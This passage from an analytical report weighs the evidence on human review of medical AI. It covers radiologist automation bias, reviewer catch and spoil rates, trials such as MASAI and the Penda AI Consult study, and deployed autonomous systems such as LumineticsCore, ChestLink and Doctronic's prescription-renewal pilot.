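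Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, offer the most detailed explanation. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past cases. The radiologists sometimes saw only the image, and sometimes also saw the AI system's estimated probabilities of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

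The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates didn't improve their performance on average. Seeing the clinical history did improve it, so the radiologists had useful information that the software lacked, and combining that information with the software's estimates could have helped.

The radiologists gave the AI estimates too little weight, but this explains only part of the missing gain. A radiologist who only partly trusts accurate software still adjusts her estimate in the right direction, so she should do better than she would without it, even if she does worse than the software alone.

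The radiologists' second mistake, which can make them worse off, was to treat the AI estimate as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose one in five similar patients has pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. A faint shadow multiplies the odds by four, so the radiologist puts the probability at 50%. The software also multiplies the odds by four. If it used separate evidence, she should multiply again and reach 80%. But if it reacted to the same shadow, its agreement adds no evidence, and she should stay at 50%.

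Agarwal and colleagues found that AI help improved the readings when the software was highly confident, but made them worse when the software was uncertain or when the radiologists were confident. They conclude that most cases should go either to the AI system or to a radiologist without it, unless radiologists can learn to combine the information correctly. This supports the separate roles that Rajpurkar, a co-author of the study, proposes with Topol. But the experiment used an older image classifier, so its results may not hold for software that presents findings differently.

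Review also fails when the clinician and the AI system find the same cases difficult. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers don't make the same errors for the same reasons. In the CORA experiment, the physicians' first answers were wrong on 27% of the questions that CORA got right, but on 48% of those it got wrong. In the 44 decisions where both started out wrong, no physician ended up with the right answer.

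Individual readers differ widely from these averages. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit, so a hospital can't simply assign review to its most senior radiologists. Experts in the smaller mammography study were better at resisting wrong suggestions, but a good reviewer also has to accept correct ones.

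### Where the combination did better

AI assistance has helped in some studies. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes one in which 61 readers from 17 countries assessed 360 prostate MRI scans. With AI, sensitivity for significant cancer rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. Because specificity also rose, the readers weren't just flagging more patients.

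*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed samples with and without AI. The AI prediction they were shown was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). AI improved diagnoses more often than it worsened them. Accuracy fell in 32 observations, and the researchers attributed 12 of these to a pathologist adopting a wrong prediction.

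In both studies, the software was built for a narrow task, and its errors occurred naturally rather than being planted. Those errors were rare in the pathology trial, so readers had few chances to be misled. But both studies tested whether readers did better with AI than without it, which is easier than doing better than the AI system alone. The CORA physicians also did better with AI than without it.

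More accurate software doesn't remove automation bias. In a study by Lee and colleagues, summarised in the same radiology review, 30 radiologists and trainees looked for lung cancers on 120 chest X-rays. A more accurate system improved their performance more but also made them more willing to accept its suggestions.

### Measured error rates in the decision rule

Under the rule from the theory section, an agent should act alone when L(p − q) is less than c, where p is its own error rate, q is the error rate after review, L is the harm per error and c is the cost of a review. If 28 of the 40 suggestions in the mammography experiment were correct, the results give a value of q for each group of readers. For inexperienced readers, q is 0.7 × 20.3% + 0.3 × 80.2%, or about 38%.

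| Reviewers | AI alone wrong (p) | Wrong after review (q) | p − q |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced, mammography | 30% | 38% | −8 points |
| Moderately experienced, mammography | 30% | 36% | −6 points |
| Very experienced, mammography | 30% | 29% | +1 point |
| Physicians with CORA | 12.5% | 17.4% | −5 points |

Where p − q is negative, the review adds errors, so under the rule it should be dropped however serious an error is. For the very experienced radiologists, a review that costs 15 is worthwhile once the harm per error exceeds about 1,200. As in the theory section, a useless review doesn't make the software fit to act alone.

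These values can't be carried straight over to a real agent, partly because the researchers chose the error rates. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the main mammography set and half of the cases in one group of the Qazi trial. It is more useful to separate two abilities of the reviewer. If she catches a share *d* of the errors and spoils a share *f* of the correct outputs, then

p − q = pd − (1 − p)f.

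In the theory section's example, the agent errs in 0.5% of cases, reviewers catch 40% of the errors, and review becomes worthwhile once the harm per error reaches 7,500. The next table keeps that agent and the cost of 15 per review, but uses the two catch rates that Gertz and colleagues measured for radiologists checking reports.

| Errors caught (d) | Review worthwhile above this harm, if it spoils no correct output | The same, if it spoils 1 in 1,000 |
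|---|---:|---:|
| 89.3% (senior radiologists) | 3,400 | 4,300 |
| 80.0% (other specialists and trainees) | 3,800 | 5,000 |

If either group changed 5 correct outputs in 1,000 to wrong ones, its review would add more errors than it removed. Because an accurate agent makes few errors for a reviewer to catch, even a careful reviewer can make its results worse by changing a small share of its many correct outputs. The CORA physicians caught 34% of the errors and went wrong on 10% of the correct answers, so their review would improve a system's results only if the system was wrong more than about 24% of the time.

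Both abilities may also differ outside the laboratory. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated. Clinicians may watch less closely when errors are rare, which would make the laboratory catch rates too high. But they may also take more care in practice, where a misread case can harm a patient and they have to answer for the result. A hospital therefore needs its own measurements of both abilities.

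### Loss of skill

Regular use of AI might also reduce the reviewer's ability, which the rule treats as fixed. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI, before and after clinics began using AI to help find precancerous growths. Doctors found growths in a smaller share of patients afterwards. If relying on the software caused the decline, those doctors would also be worse at noticing what it missed.

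A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The doctors may have become busier, or the patients examined without AI may have changed. Suppose doctors find growths in 40% of high-risk patients and 20% of others. If the share of high-risk patients among those examined without AI fell from 40% to 20%, the detection rate would fall from 28% to 24% without any loss of skill. The share could fall this way if doctors used AI mainly for patients they were worried about.

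A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then test all of them without it on similar patients. Until such a study is done, the colonoscopy result is a good reason to monitor how well doctors perform without AI, but it does not prove that using AI makes that performance worse.

Trainees face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* gives the example of software that moves urgent scans to the top of the list. The trainee learns from the alert that something is wrong before she has looked at the scan, so she loses the chance to find it herself. A hospital that relies on prior review will need some of today's trainees as reviewers in ten years.

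### Remedies for weak review

#### Deciding before seeing the AI answer

If a radiologist records her own reading before seeing the software's, the software can't influence that first reading. The CORA physicians recorded their answers first and still gave up 17 of 48 correct ones, but the experiment had no comparison group to show whether they would have given up more without this step.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested ways for 70 clinicians to work with AI on diagnoses. *AI Consilium* reports that clinicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, but neither arrangement clearly beat AI alone. Because this result concerns overall performance, it doesn't establish that clinicians catch more AI errors when they make their own diagnosis before seeing the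 AI's. A related approach, cognitive forcing, makes clinicians stop and check their reasoning for mistakes. It did not reduce diagnostic errors in a trial of medical students cited in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*.

Recording a first opinion also lets the hospital keep measuring how well its clinicians perform without the software, which could reveal a loss of skill early. But it takes up the time that the software was supposed to save.

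#### Showing uncertainty

The best evidence for a remedy comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of 72 physicians trained in AI. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and the researchers had planted serious errors in three of its recommendations. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who did not see this information, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

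The trial tested both signals together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light also depends on the other models detecting the mistake, and planted errors may be easier to detect than those a model makes on its own. When Ghafouri combined six language-model judges, their score for telling faulty runs from correct ones rose only from 0.81 to 0.85, because the judges tended to make the same errors.

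Showing clinicians a probability is also not enough on its own. The radiologists in the Agarwal experiment saw probabilities, and their readings got worse when the software was uncertain. A warning to look again may be easier to use than a probability that clinicians have to combine with their own estimate. Explanations have a poorer record. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

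#### Sampling and planted errors

A hospital could have a second clinician closely recheck a random sample of the outputs that others have approved. Suppose an agent prepares 10,000 orders a year for doctors to approve, 2% of them are wrong, and the doctors catch half of those. Then 100 wrong orders reach patients. Rechecking 500 approved orders would find about five wrong ones, enough to show that doctors are missing errors but far too few to compare one doctor with another.

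A hospital can measure how often doctors catch errors faster by planting errors than by waiting for natural ones. Collecting 100 natural errors would take 5,000 of these orders, and someone would first have to discover which orders were wrong. If the hospital plants 100 errors and doctors catch 60, it can estimate a catch rate of roughly 50% to 70%. It should plant omissions as well as wrong doses, since a reviewer who is good at spotting a tenfold overdose may still not notice that a blood test is missing. The test also needs correct outputs, so that the hospital can count how many the reviewers wrongly change.

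Knowing that some errors are planted might keep doctors alert, but it could also teach them to look for the kind of mistake the hospital usually plants. The ordering system must stop every planted order from reaching the pharmacy, even if a doctor signs it. When a doctor misses a planted error, the hospital can show her the case the same day, whereas a natural mistake might not be discovered for years.

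## Trials and prospective studies in patient care

To learn what happens to patients once software influences their care, researchers have to run it in a working clinic rather than test it on stored cases or planted errors. They also have to follow the patients, ideally after assigning them at random to care with or without the software. Most such trials have given the software little authority, and a good result is evidence only for giving it that much.

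### One radiologist or two

The largest randomised trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), took place in breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, software helped radiologists spot suspicious findings and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software could therefore drop the second reading on its own, but it couldn't clear a woman or call her back for tests.

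*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. A high rate suggests that screening is missing cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group.

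| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the MASAI trial, screening with AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier MASAI analysis in which radiologists recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without it.

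The researchers had aimed to show that AI would raise the interval-cancer rate by no more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly met its goal but did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. RACGP, Australia's college of general practitioners, reported that women in the AI group were 12% less likely to have a cancer diagnosis in the years after their screen. That is true of the women in the trial, but the difference could be due to chance.

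The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. About 82 interval cancers appeared later in the AI group and 93 in the other group. So screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced after the two years. Others might never have harmed the woman, so finding them would have exposed her to treatment she didn't need. Sensitivity rises in both cases because it is the share of known cancers that screening found.

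The trial also can't separate the effect of dropping one reader from the effect of helping the other. If single reading missed some cancers but the software helped find more, the total would still look good. MASAI therefore supports making both changes together. It does not show that a clinic could safely drop the second radiologist without giving the first this help, or that it could drop both radiologists.

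### The German study and its missing randomisation

In PRAIM, a German study, Eisemann and colleagues analyzed data from 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. The software had less authority than in MASAI. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal, and it showed an alert if a radiologist had judged a highly suspicious one to be normal. The radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

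Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than the 5.7 found without it. They recalled slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The alert appeared for 2,233 films. Radiologists changed their reading of 1,077 of these, and 204 of the women whose readings changed had cancer. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

The main weakness is that radiologists chose, film by film, whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the films tagged as normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. The AI group therefore had more films tagged as normal. Some teams also used the AI viewer far more than others.

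Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan to correct for this, adjusting for the team of readers and for whether the software had tagged the film as normal. The adjustment made a large difference. In the raw figures, radiologists recalled more women in the AI group (44.5 per 1,000, compared with 38.4), and the group's advantage in cancer detection was only 6.4 per 1,000 to 6.0. The researchers tested their method with a placebo comparison, which should have shown no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. But the plausible range ran from about −10% to +12%, so the test could have missed a sizeable bias.

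An adjustment can only correct for what the researchers recorded. If a radiologist opened a film, noticed something odd and switched viewers to discuss it more easily with colleagues, the tag wouldn't record her reason. That habit would move cancers into the comparison group and make AI look worse than it is, while other habits could do the opposite. MASAI assigned women to groups at random, so radiologists' habits could not affect which group a woman joined.

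PRAIM also found more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that doesn't always become invasive. Overall detection rose by one cancer per 1,000 women, and ductal carcinoma in situ accounted for 0.6 of that increase. The study had not yet measured interval cancers, so its results don't show how much of the increase benefited patients.

#### What if nobody read the normal films?

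The German data can also be used for a rough test of autonomous clearing. The software tagged 154,891 films in the AI group as normal. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers. At the average of 39 seconds per normal film, each reader would spend about 84 hours for every cancer found. Under the decision rule from the theory section, a hospital might reasonably stop reading these films, especially since nearly all the recalls were false alarms.

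Radiologists read all the cases that the software tagged as normal, but Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the software had closed those cases by itself. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls would have been 15% lower, and the reading work would have fallen by 56.7%.

The calculation also leaves out any cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed. Radiologists spent 16 seconds or less on half of the films tagged normal. In the comparison group, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 films that the software classified as normal, almost twice the rate in the AI group. The tag may have made radiologists less careful (automation bias), but with so few cancers and no randomisation, the difference could have other causes. Counting interval cancers among women whose films were tagged normal would give a better estimate of how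 often the software is wrong.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's mammography software at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The incoming films differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold for flagging a case. If the software had been closing cases by itself, the old threshold would have affected patients before the reset.

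### Warnings to clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have completed three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician makes every decision and can ignore a yellow signal, but a red one opens a warning that she must acknowledge before continuing.

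Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool, 39,849 visits in all. Independent physicians read the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. This was a quality-improvement study, not a randomised trial, and some of its authors were OpenAI employees.

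The share of AI-group visits that started with a red signal fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues think clinicians were learning from the warnings, which would be the opposite of the loss of skill that researchers suspect in colonoscopy. But clinicians might also have learned which details to type to avoid a warning.

In a later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

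After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher. The two results can differ because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The busiest clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group, while another contributed 90 and 585. If some clinics see sicker patients, comparing the raw rates means comparing different populations. The adjusted result was still compatible with no effect. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

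An average like this can include large benefits for a few people. Njeri, a Penda clinician, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch a child's illness, which a specialist later confirmed. On any other day, she said, the child "would have just gone home". Her story shows that a warning can change a child's care, but not how often this happens or how often a warning misleads a clinician.

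Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial and considered 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and did not follow it in 232. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. The trial therefore tested advice that clinicians often used badly, and the advice might do more for patients if clinicians used it better.

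#### Better notes or better care?

The physicians who reviewed 2,000 of the trial's records rated notes written with AI much higher, and the odds that they considered the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with AI. Yet patients did about equally well with or without it. The tool may have improved clinicians' notes more than their care, and a reviewer who sees only the record can't distinguish better notes from better care.

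In a study at two clinics in Nigeria, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, read a language model's feedback and then revised the plan. A physician at the clinic independently examined the same patient, provided the treatment and later rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Neither the model's advice nor the health worker's plan affected treatment, so the software had no authority here.

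The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests supported the examining physicians' assessment. The feedback led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but it added unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia and did not significantly increase the number of cases detected.

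The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. For tests and prescriptions, following a recommendation was about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's own as towards it. Health workers, who had real patients in front of them, followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

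The physicians at the clinic can be wrong too, and the health workers knew that their plans wouldn't be used. But the Nigerian result is a good reason to doubt that errors in the care patients received at Penda fell as much as reviewers found from records.

### AMIE with real patients

Google's AMIE has now been tested with real patients as well as actors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) recruited 100 adults with urgent-care appointments at a Boston primary-care practice. Each patient described the problem to AMIE by text up to five days before the visit. AMIE asked questions, then listed possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with their clinician, who received the transcript and a summary.

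Unlike guardrailed AMIE, this version could show the patient possible diagnoses straight away. But a physician watched every conversation live, could stop it, and spoke to the patient immediately afterwards to correct mistakes. AMIE also drafted treatment plans, which the researchers kept from both patients and clinicians.

The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation under the study's safety rules, though this result is compatible with a true rate of such stops of up to about 3%. They spoke up three times: once to check symptoms and rule out an emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE about the date of an operation. Without a supervisor, a clinic would lose these interventions, but the study doesn't show whether the patients' own clinicians would have dealt with the same points later.

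AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointment, and its first choice was right for 55. Physicians who compared the plans without knowing their source rated AMIE's diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans about as highly as the clinicians', but found them less practical and less cost-effective.

The clinicians in this comparison had AMIE's transcript, and 44 of the 60 who returned a survey did not report lacking time to read it, so the comparison does not show how AMIE performs against clinicians working alone. AMIE's list could also have influenced the diagnosis that later counted as correct, which no diagnostic test confirmed for 52 patients. Unlike AMIE, the clinicians could examine the patient.

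The patients were also a selected group. They needed a single main complaint, English as their main language and a device larger than a phone. The study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health problems. In two conversations, the patient turned out to want to discuss an excluded problem that the booking hadn't mentioned. An agent used more widely would have to recognise such patients and escalate their cases.

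The live supervision was sensible for a first study but would be uneconomical in routine use, because it took a physician's full attention to save another clinician part of the history-taking. The next step would be to let the physician review the transcript after the conversation and measure how often that delay matters. Brodeur and colleagues' study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's health.

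### Insulin doses that change without review

The software with the most authority in any of these trials was simple. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of a voice assistant for people with type 2 diabetes at four Stanford clinics. A clinician first chose the starting dose, the target blood sugar and the rules for changing the dose. Each day, patients told a smart speaker their latest blood sugar and how much insulin they had taken, and it told them what dose to take next.

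The dose changes were autonomous and followed fixed rules, as with the later UpDoc app. Clinicians could see the data throughout and changed the settings for 4 of the 16 patients in the AI group.

| Over eight weeks | Voice assistant | Usual care |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients | 16 | 16 |
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Reached target blood sugar | 13 | 4 |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
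| Episodes of mildly low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |

The difference is large enough to be convincing despite the small sample. It probably comes more from frequent adjustment than from conversation, since patients in usual care mostly had to wait for an appointment. A nurse who phoned every few days might have done as well, at a higher cost. The trial therefore shows that waiting for prior review can itself harm patients by leaving their blood sugar too high.

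The trial provides much less evidence about rare dangers. Nobody had severely low blood sugar, but with 16 patients that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17% over eight weeks. The researchers randomised 39 people, but only 32 completed enrolment, and everyone knew which treatment they were getting.

Adaptive software doesn't always do better than fixed rules. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial in which Unsworth and colleagues compared an insulin calculator that learned from past cases with an ordinary one in people with type 1 diabetes. The learning calculator did not improve blood sugar control. Patients accepted 79% of its mealtime doses, compared with 94% of the ordinary calculator's. They could overrule either one, so by rejecting more of the learning calculator's doses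 they may have hidden a benefit or avoided bad advice.

No randomised trial from 2026 appears to have let a language-model agent diagnose or treat patients without prior review. Agweyu and colleagues cite two randomised chatbot trials from that year, one in primary care and one about moving patients from primary care to a specialist, but talking to patients requires less authority than prescribing for them. Xu and colleagues surveyed 223 healthcare-agent studies published up to October 2025 and found that research was still concentrated in benchmarks and controlled settings. Companies already selling products that act without prior review must therefore rely on other evidence.

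### Chasing overdue scans

Software that tracks follow-up for patients like Ruth Adler has even less trial evidence behind it. The Parkland result measures how many recommendations the agent found, not how many patients came back for a scan. In the European lung-nodule pilot, people, not software, did the tracking. No randomised trial appears to have measured whether tracking software leads to earlier cancer diagnoses.

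A trial could measure scan attendance quite easily. If 37% of patients missed their follow-up, about the share in the Californian study, and an agent's reminders reduced this to 27%, a trial of about 700 patients could detect the difference. But higher attendance isn't always better, since many of the Danish patients without a scan had a very low risk of cancer. An agent that sent all of them for a CT would raise attendance but expose some to needless radiation and biopsies. The trial would also have to count late diagnoses and unnecessary procedures, which are less common than missed scans.

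### Rare harms and short-lived models

The number of patients a trial needs depends heavily on how common the outcome is. The next table gives the approximate total needed for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about a quarter in the outcome rate, with equal groups and the usual threshold for statistical significance. The rates without AI come from the Californian study and the Penda trial, and the rates with AI are hypothetical.

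| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Patients needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Missed follow-up scan | 37% | 27% | 700 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.0% | 1.5% | 22,000 |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.4% | 0.3% | 109,000 |

The Penda trial analysed 9,347 patients, too few to reliably detect even a one-quarter reduction in treatment failures. It recorded 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths, and reviewers attributed none to the software. Agweyu and colleagues say detecting a modest difference in such events could take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial. Trials that randomise clinicians need even more patients, because patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results.

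A hospital that wants to drop prior review usually has to show that patients will be no worse off, as in MASAI. It must first choose how much extra harm it would accept, and a stricter limit requires more patients. MASAI enrolled more than 100,000 women, enough to rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers. Assuming no true effect, ruling out a 10% rise would have taken nearly four times as many women.

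The software may have changed by the time a large trial ends. MASAI enrolled its first women in 2021, and its interval-cancer results were published in January 2026. The trial used Transpara version 1.7.0, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026). The Penda trial used a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and its results were published more than a year later. Brodeur and colleagues had to replace AMIE's underlying model with a smaller, faster one halfway through their study.

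Researchers can allow software updates during a trial instead of testing a single version. PRAIM's software went through ten updates, including three to its AI models. Allowing updates reflects how the software is used in practice, but a bad version that ran for only a few weeks could go unnoticed in the overall result. Results from a single version are easier to interpret, but hospitals may no longer be able to buy that version.

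In mammography, researchers can partly get around this by running a new version on the saved mammograms and using the women's later diagnoses to check whether it would have sent the same cancers to two readers. They can't do this with a conversational agent, because a new model may ask different questions and the old transcript doesn't contain the patient's answers to them.

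## Deployed systems built to act without prior review

Some medical software already in use with patients is designed to act before any clinician has looked at the individual case. LumineticsCore and ChestLink, which classify images, received this authority years ago. UpHill and Doctronic handle conversations with patients.

| System | What it does itself | Who checks the individual case |
|---|---|---|
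| LumineticsCore | Decides whether a person with diabetes should see an eye specialist | Nobody, if the result is negative |
| ChestLink | Reports chest X-rays that it finds normal | Nobody, if it clears the film |
| UpHill | Triages people who phone for care | Nurses |
| Doctronic, in Utah | Renews existing prescriptions | A physician, in the pilot's first phase |

### Eye screening without an eye specialist

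Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, before the patient notices anything, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. LumineticsCore, formerly called IDx-DR, lets a primary-care clinic do this check. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software reports either that the patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy and should see a specialist, or that she doesn't and should return in 12 months.

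The FDA authorised it in April 2018 for adults aged 22 and over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Patients with symptoms such as persistent loss of vision need an ordinary eye examination instead. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, the software gives no result and the clinic has to retake them or refer the patient.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported the trial behind the authorisation in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 patients at ten primary-care sites and compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which had more detailed images. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%, above the minimums of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set in advance. The software gave a result for 96.1% of patients.

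If 200 of 1,000 screened patients had the disease, these rates would mean about 26 missed cases among 752 cleared patients, or 3.4%. That is high for software that nobody checks. But the software makes only one kind of decision, a specialist sees everyone it flags, and a patient whose disease it misses should be tested again a year later. The second test offers less protection if the software misses the same damage again for the same reason.

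The case for accepting those misses is that many patients would otherwise not be examined at all. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, a randomised trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21, all below the age for which the software is authorised. Everyone offered the AI examination at their diabetes clinic completed it, but only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist were examined. The software flagged 25 of the 81 people it examined. Of those 25, 16 then saw a specialist and nine did not, so a clinic that uses the software also needs someone to follow up referrals. The trial didn't measure whether screening protected anyone's sight.

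### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022. It reports a chest X-ray on its own only when it classifies the image as normal with high confidence, and it sends all other X-rays to a radiologist.

An independent Danish study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023), ran ChestLink on stored films from 1,529 patients at four hospitals. Specialists in chest imaging judged 429 of the films normal and 1,100 abnormal. ChestLink cleared 120 of the normal films (28%), or 7.8% of all films in the study. It also cleared 10 of the abnormal ones.

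Even with a sensitivity of 99.1%, ChestLink was wrong about roughly 1 in 13 of the films it cleared. Only one of the ten films it wrongly cleared had an abnormality that the specialists classed as critical. The hospitals' own radiology reports missed far more. Their sensitivity was 72% for any abnormality, against 99.1% for ChestLink, and 93.5% for critical ones, against 99.8%.

The study took place in hospitals, where most patients who have a chest X-ray are ill. In a clinic where 800 of 1,000 X-rays were normal, ChestLink would clear about 226 if it performed as it did in the study, and about 2 of those would be abnormal. It would clear almost three times as large a share of X-rays as in the study, and a cleared X-ray would be about a tenth as likely to be abnormal.

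Oxipit introduces the system in stages. The software first reads a hospital's old films, then reports new ones while radiologists check its reports, and only then reports alone. The company said in 2022 that its pilots had produced no clinically relevant errors. This is the manufacturer's own claim, and to judge it a hospital would need to know how many of the cleared films were reread and who decided which errors were relevant.

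### Telephone triage in Portugal

UpHill's software has triaged more than 40,000 callers in Portugal, deciding how urgently each needed care and where to get it. Nurses review its decisions. The dangerous mistake is to tell someone who needs an ambulance to stay home. A nurse can prevent that by checking the decision before the caller hangs up, but a review that evening may be too late for someone having a heart attack.

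The number of callers shows that people use the system but doesn't measure its safety. If it underrated the danger for 1 caller in 1,000, 40,000 calls would include 40 such mistakes. To assess safety, somebody has to count how often nurses raised the urgency and trace which callers were hospitalized after the software had advised them to wait. Until then, the record supports triage by software and nurses together, and gives little reason to remove the nurses.

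### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. In January 2026, it began a pilot in Utah in which its AI agent decides whether to renew a patient's prescription. State law normally reserves that decision for licensed professionals, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend enforcement of some state rules while a company tests a product. Whether federal law permits the pilot is disputed. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out the terms.

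#### What the agent may renew

A patient in Utah who has run out of lisinopril, for example, proves her identity through an outside service and photographs her pill bottle. The software reads the label and checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds records of dispensed drugs. If those records show a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.

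Otherwise the agent asks Adler why she takes the drug, whether it works, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or recent blood tests. It also asks about allergies and checks her other medicines for interactions. If it finds the renewal appropriate under clinical guidelines, it can send her pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. The pharmacist sees that an AI system issued it and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Adler can ask for a physician at any point. The agent must escalate if her case is complex, her information is inconsistent or her condition suggests a problem with the drug.

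Doctronic's agent may not start a drug or change a dose. In the earlier example, Adler's blood pressure was too high on 10 mg and a different agent proposed 20 mg. Doctronic's agent could only renew the 10 mg or hand her over to a clinician. Renewing it would be permitted but would leave her undertreated for up to three months.

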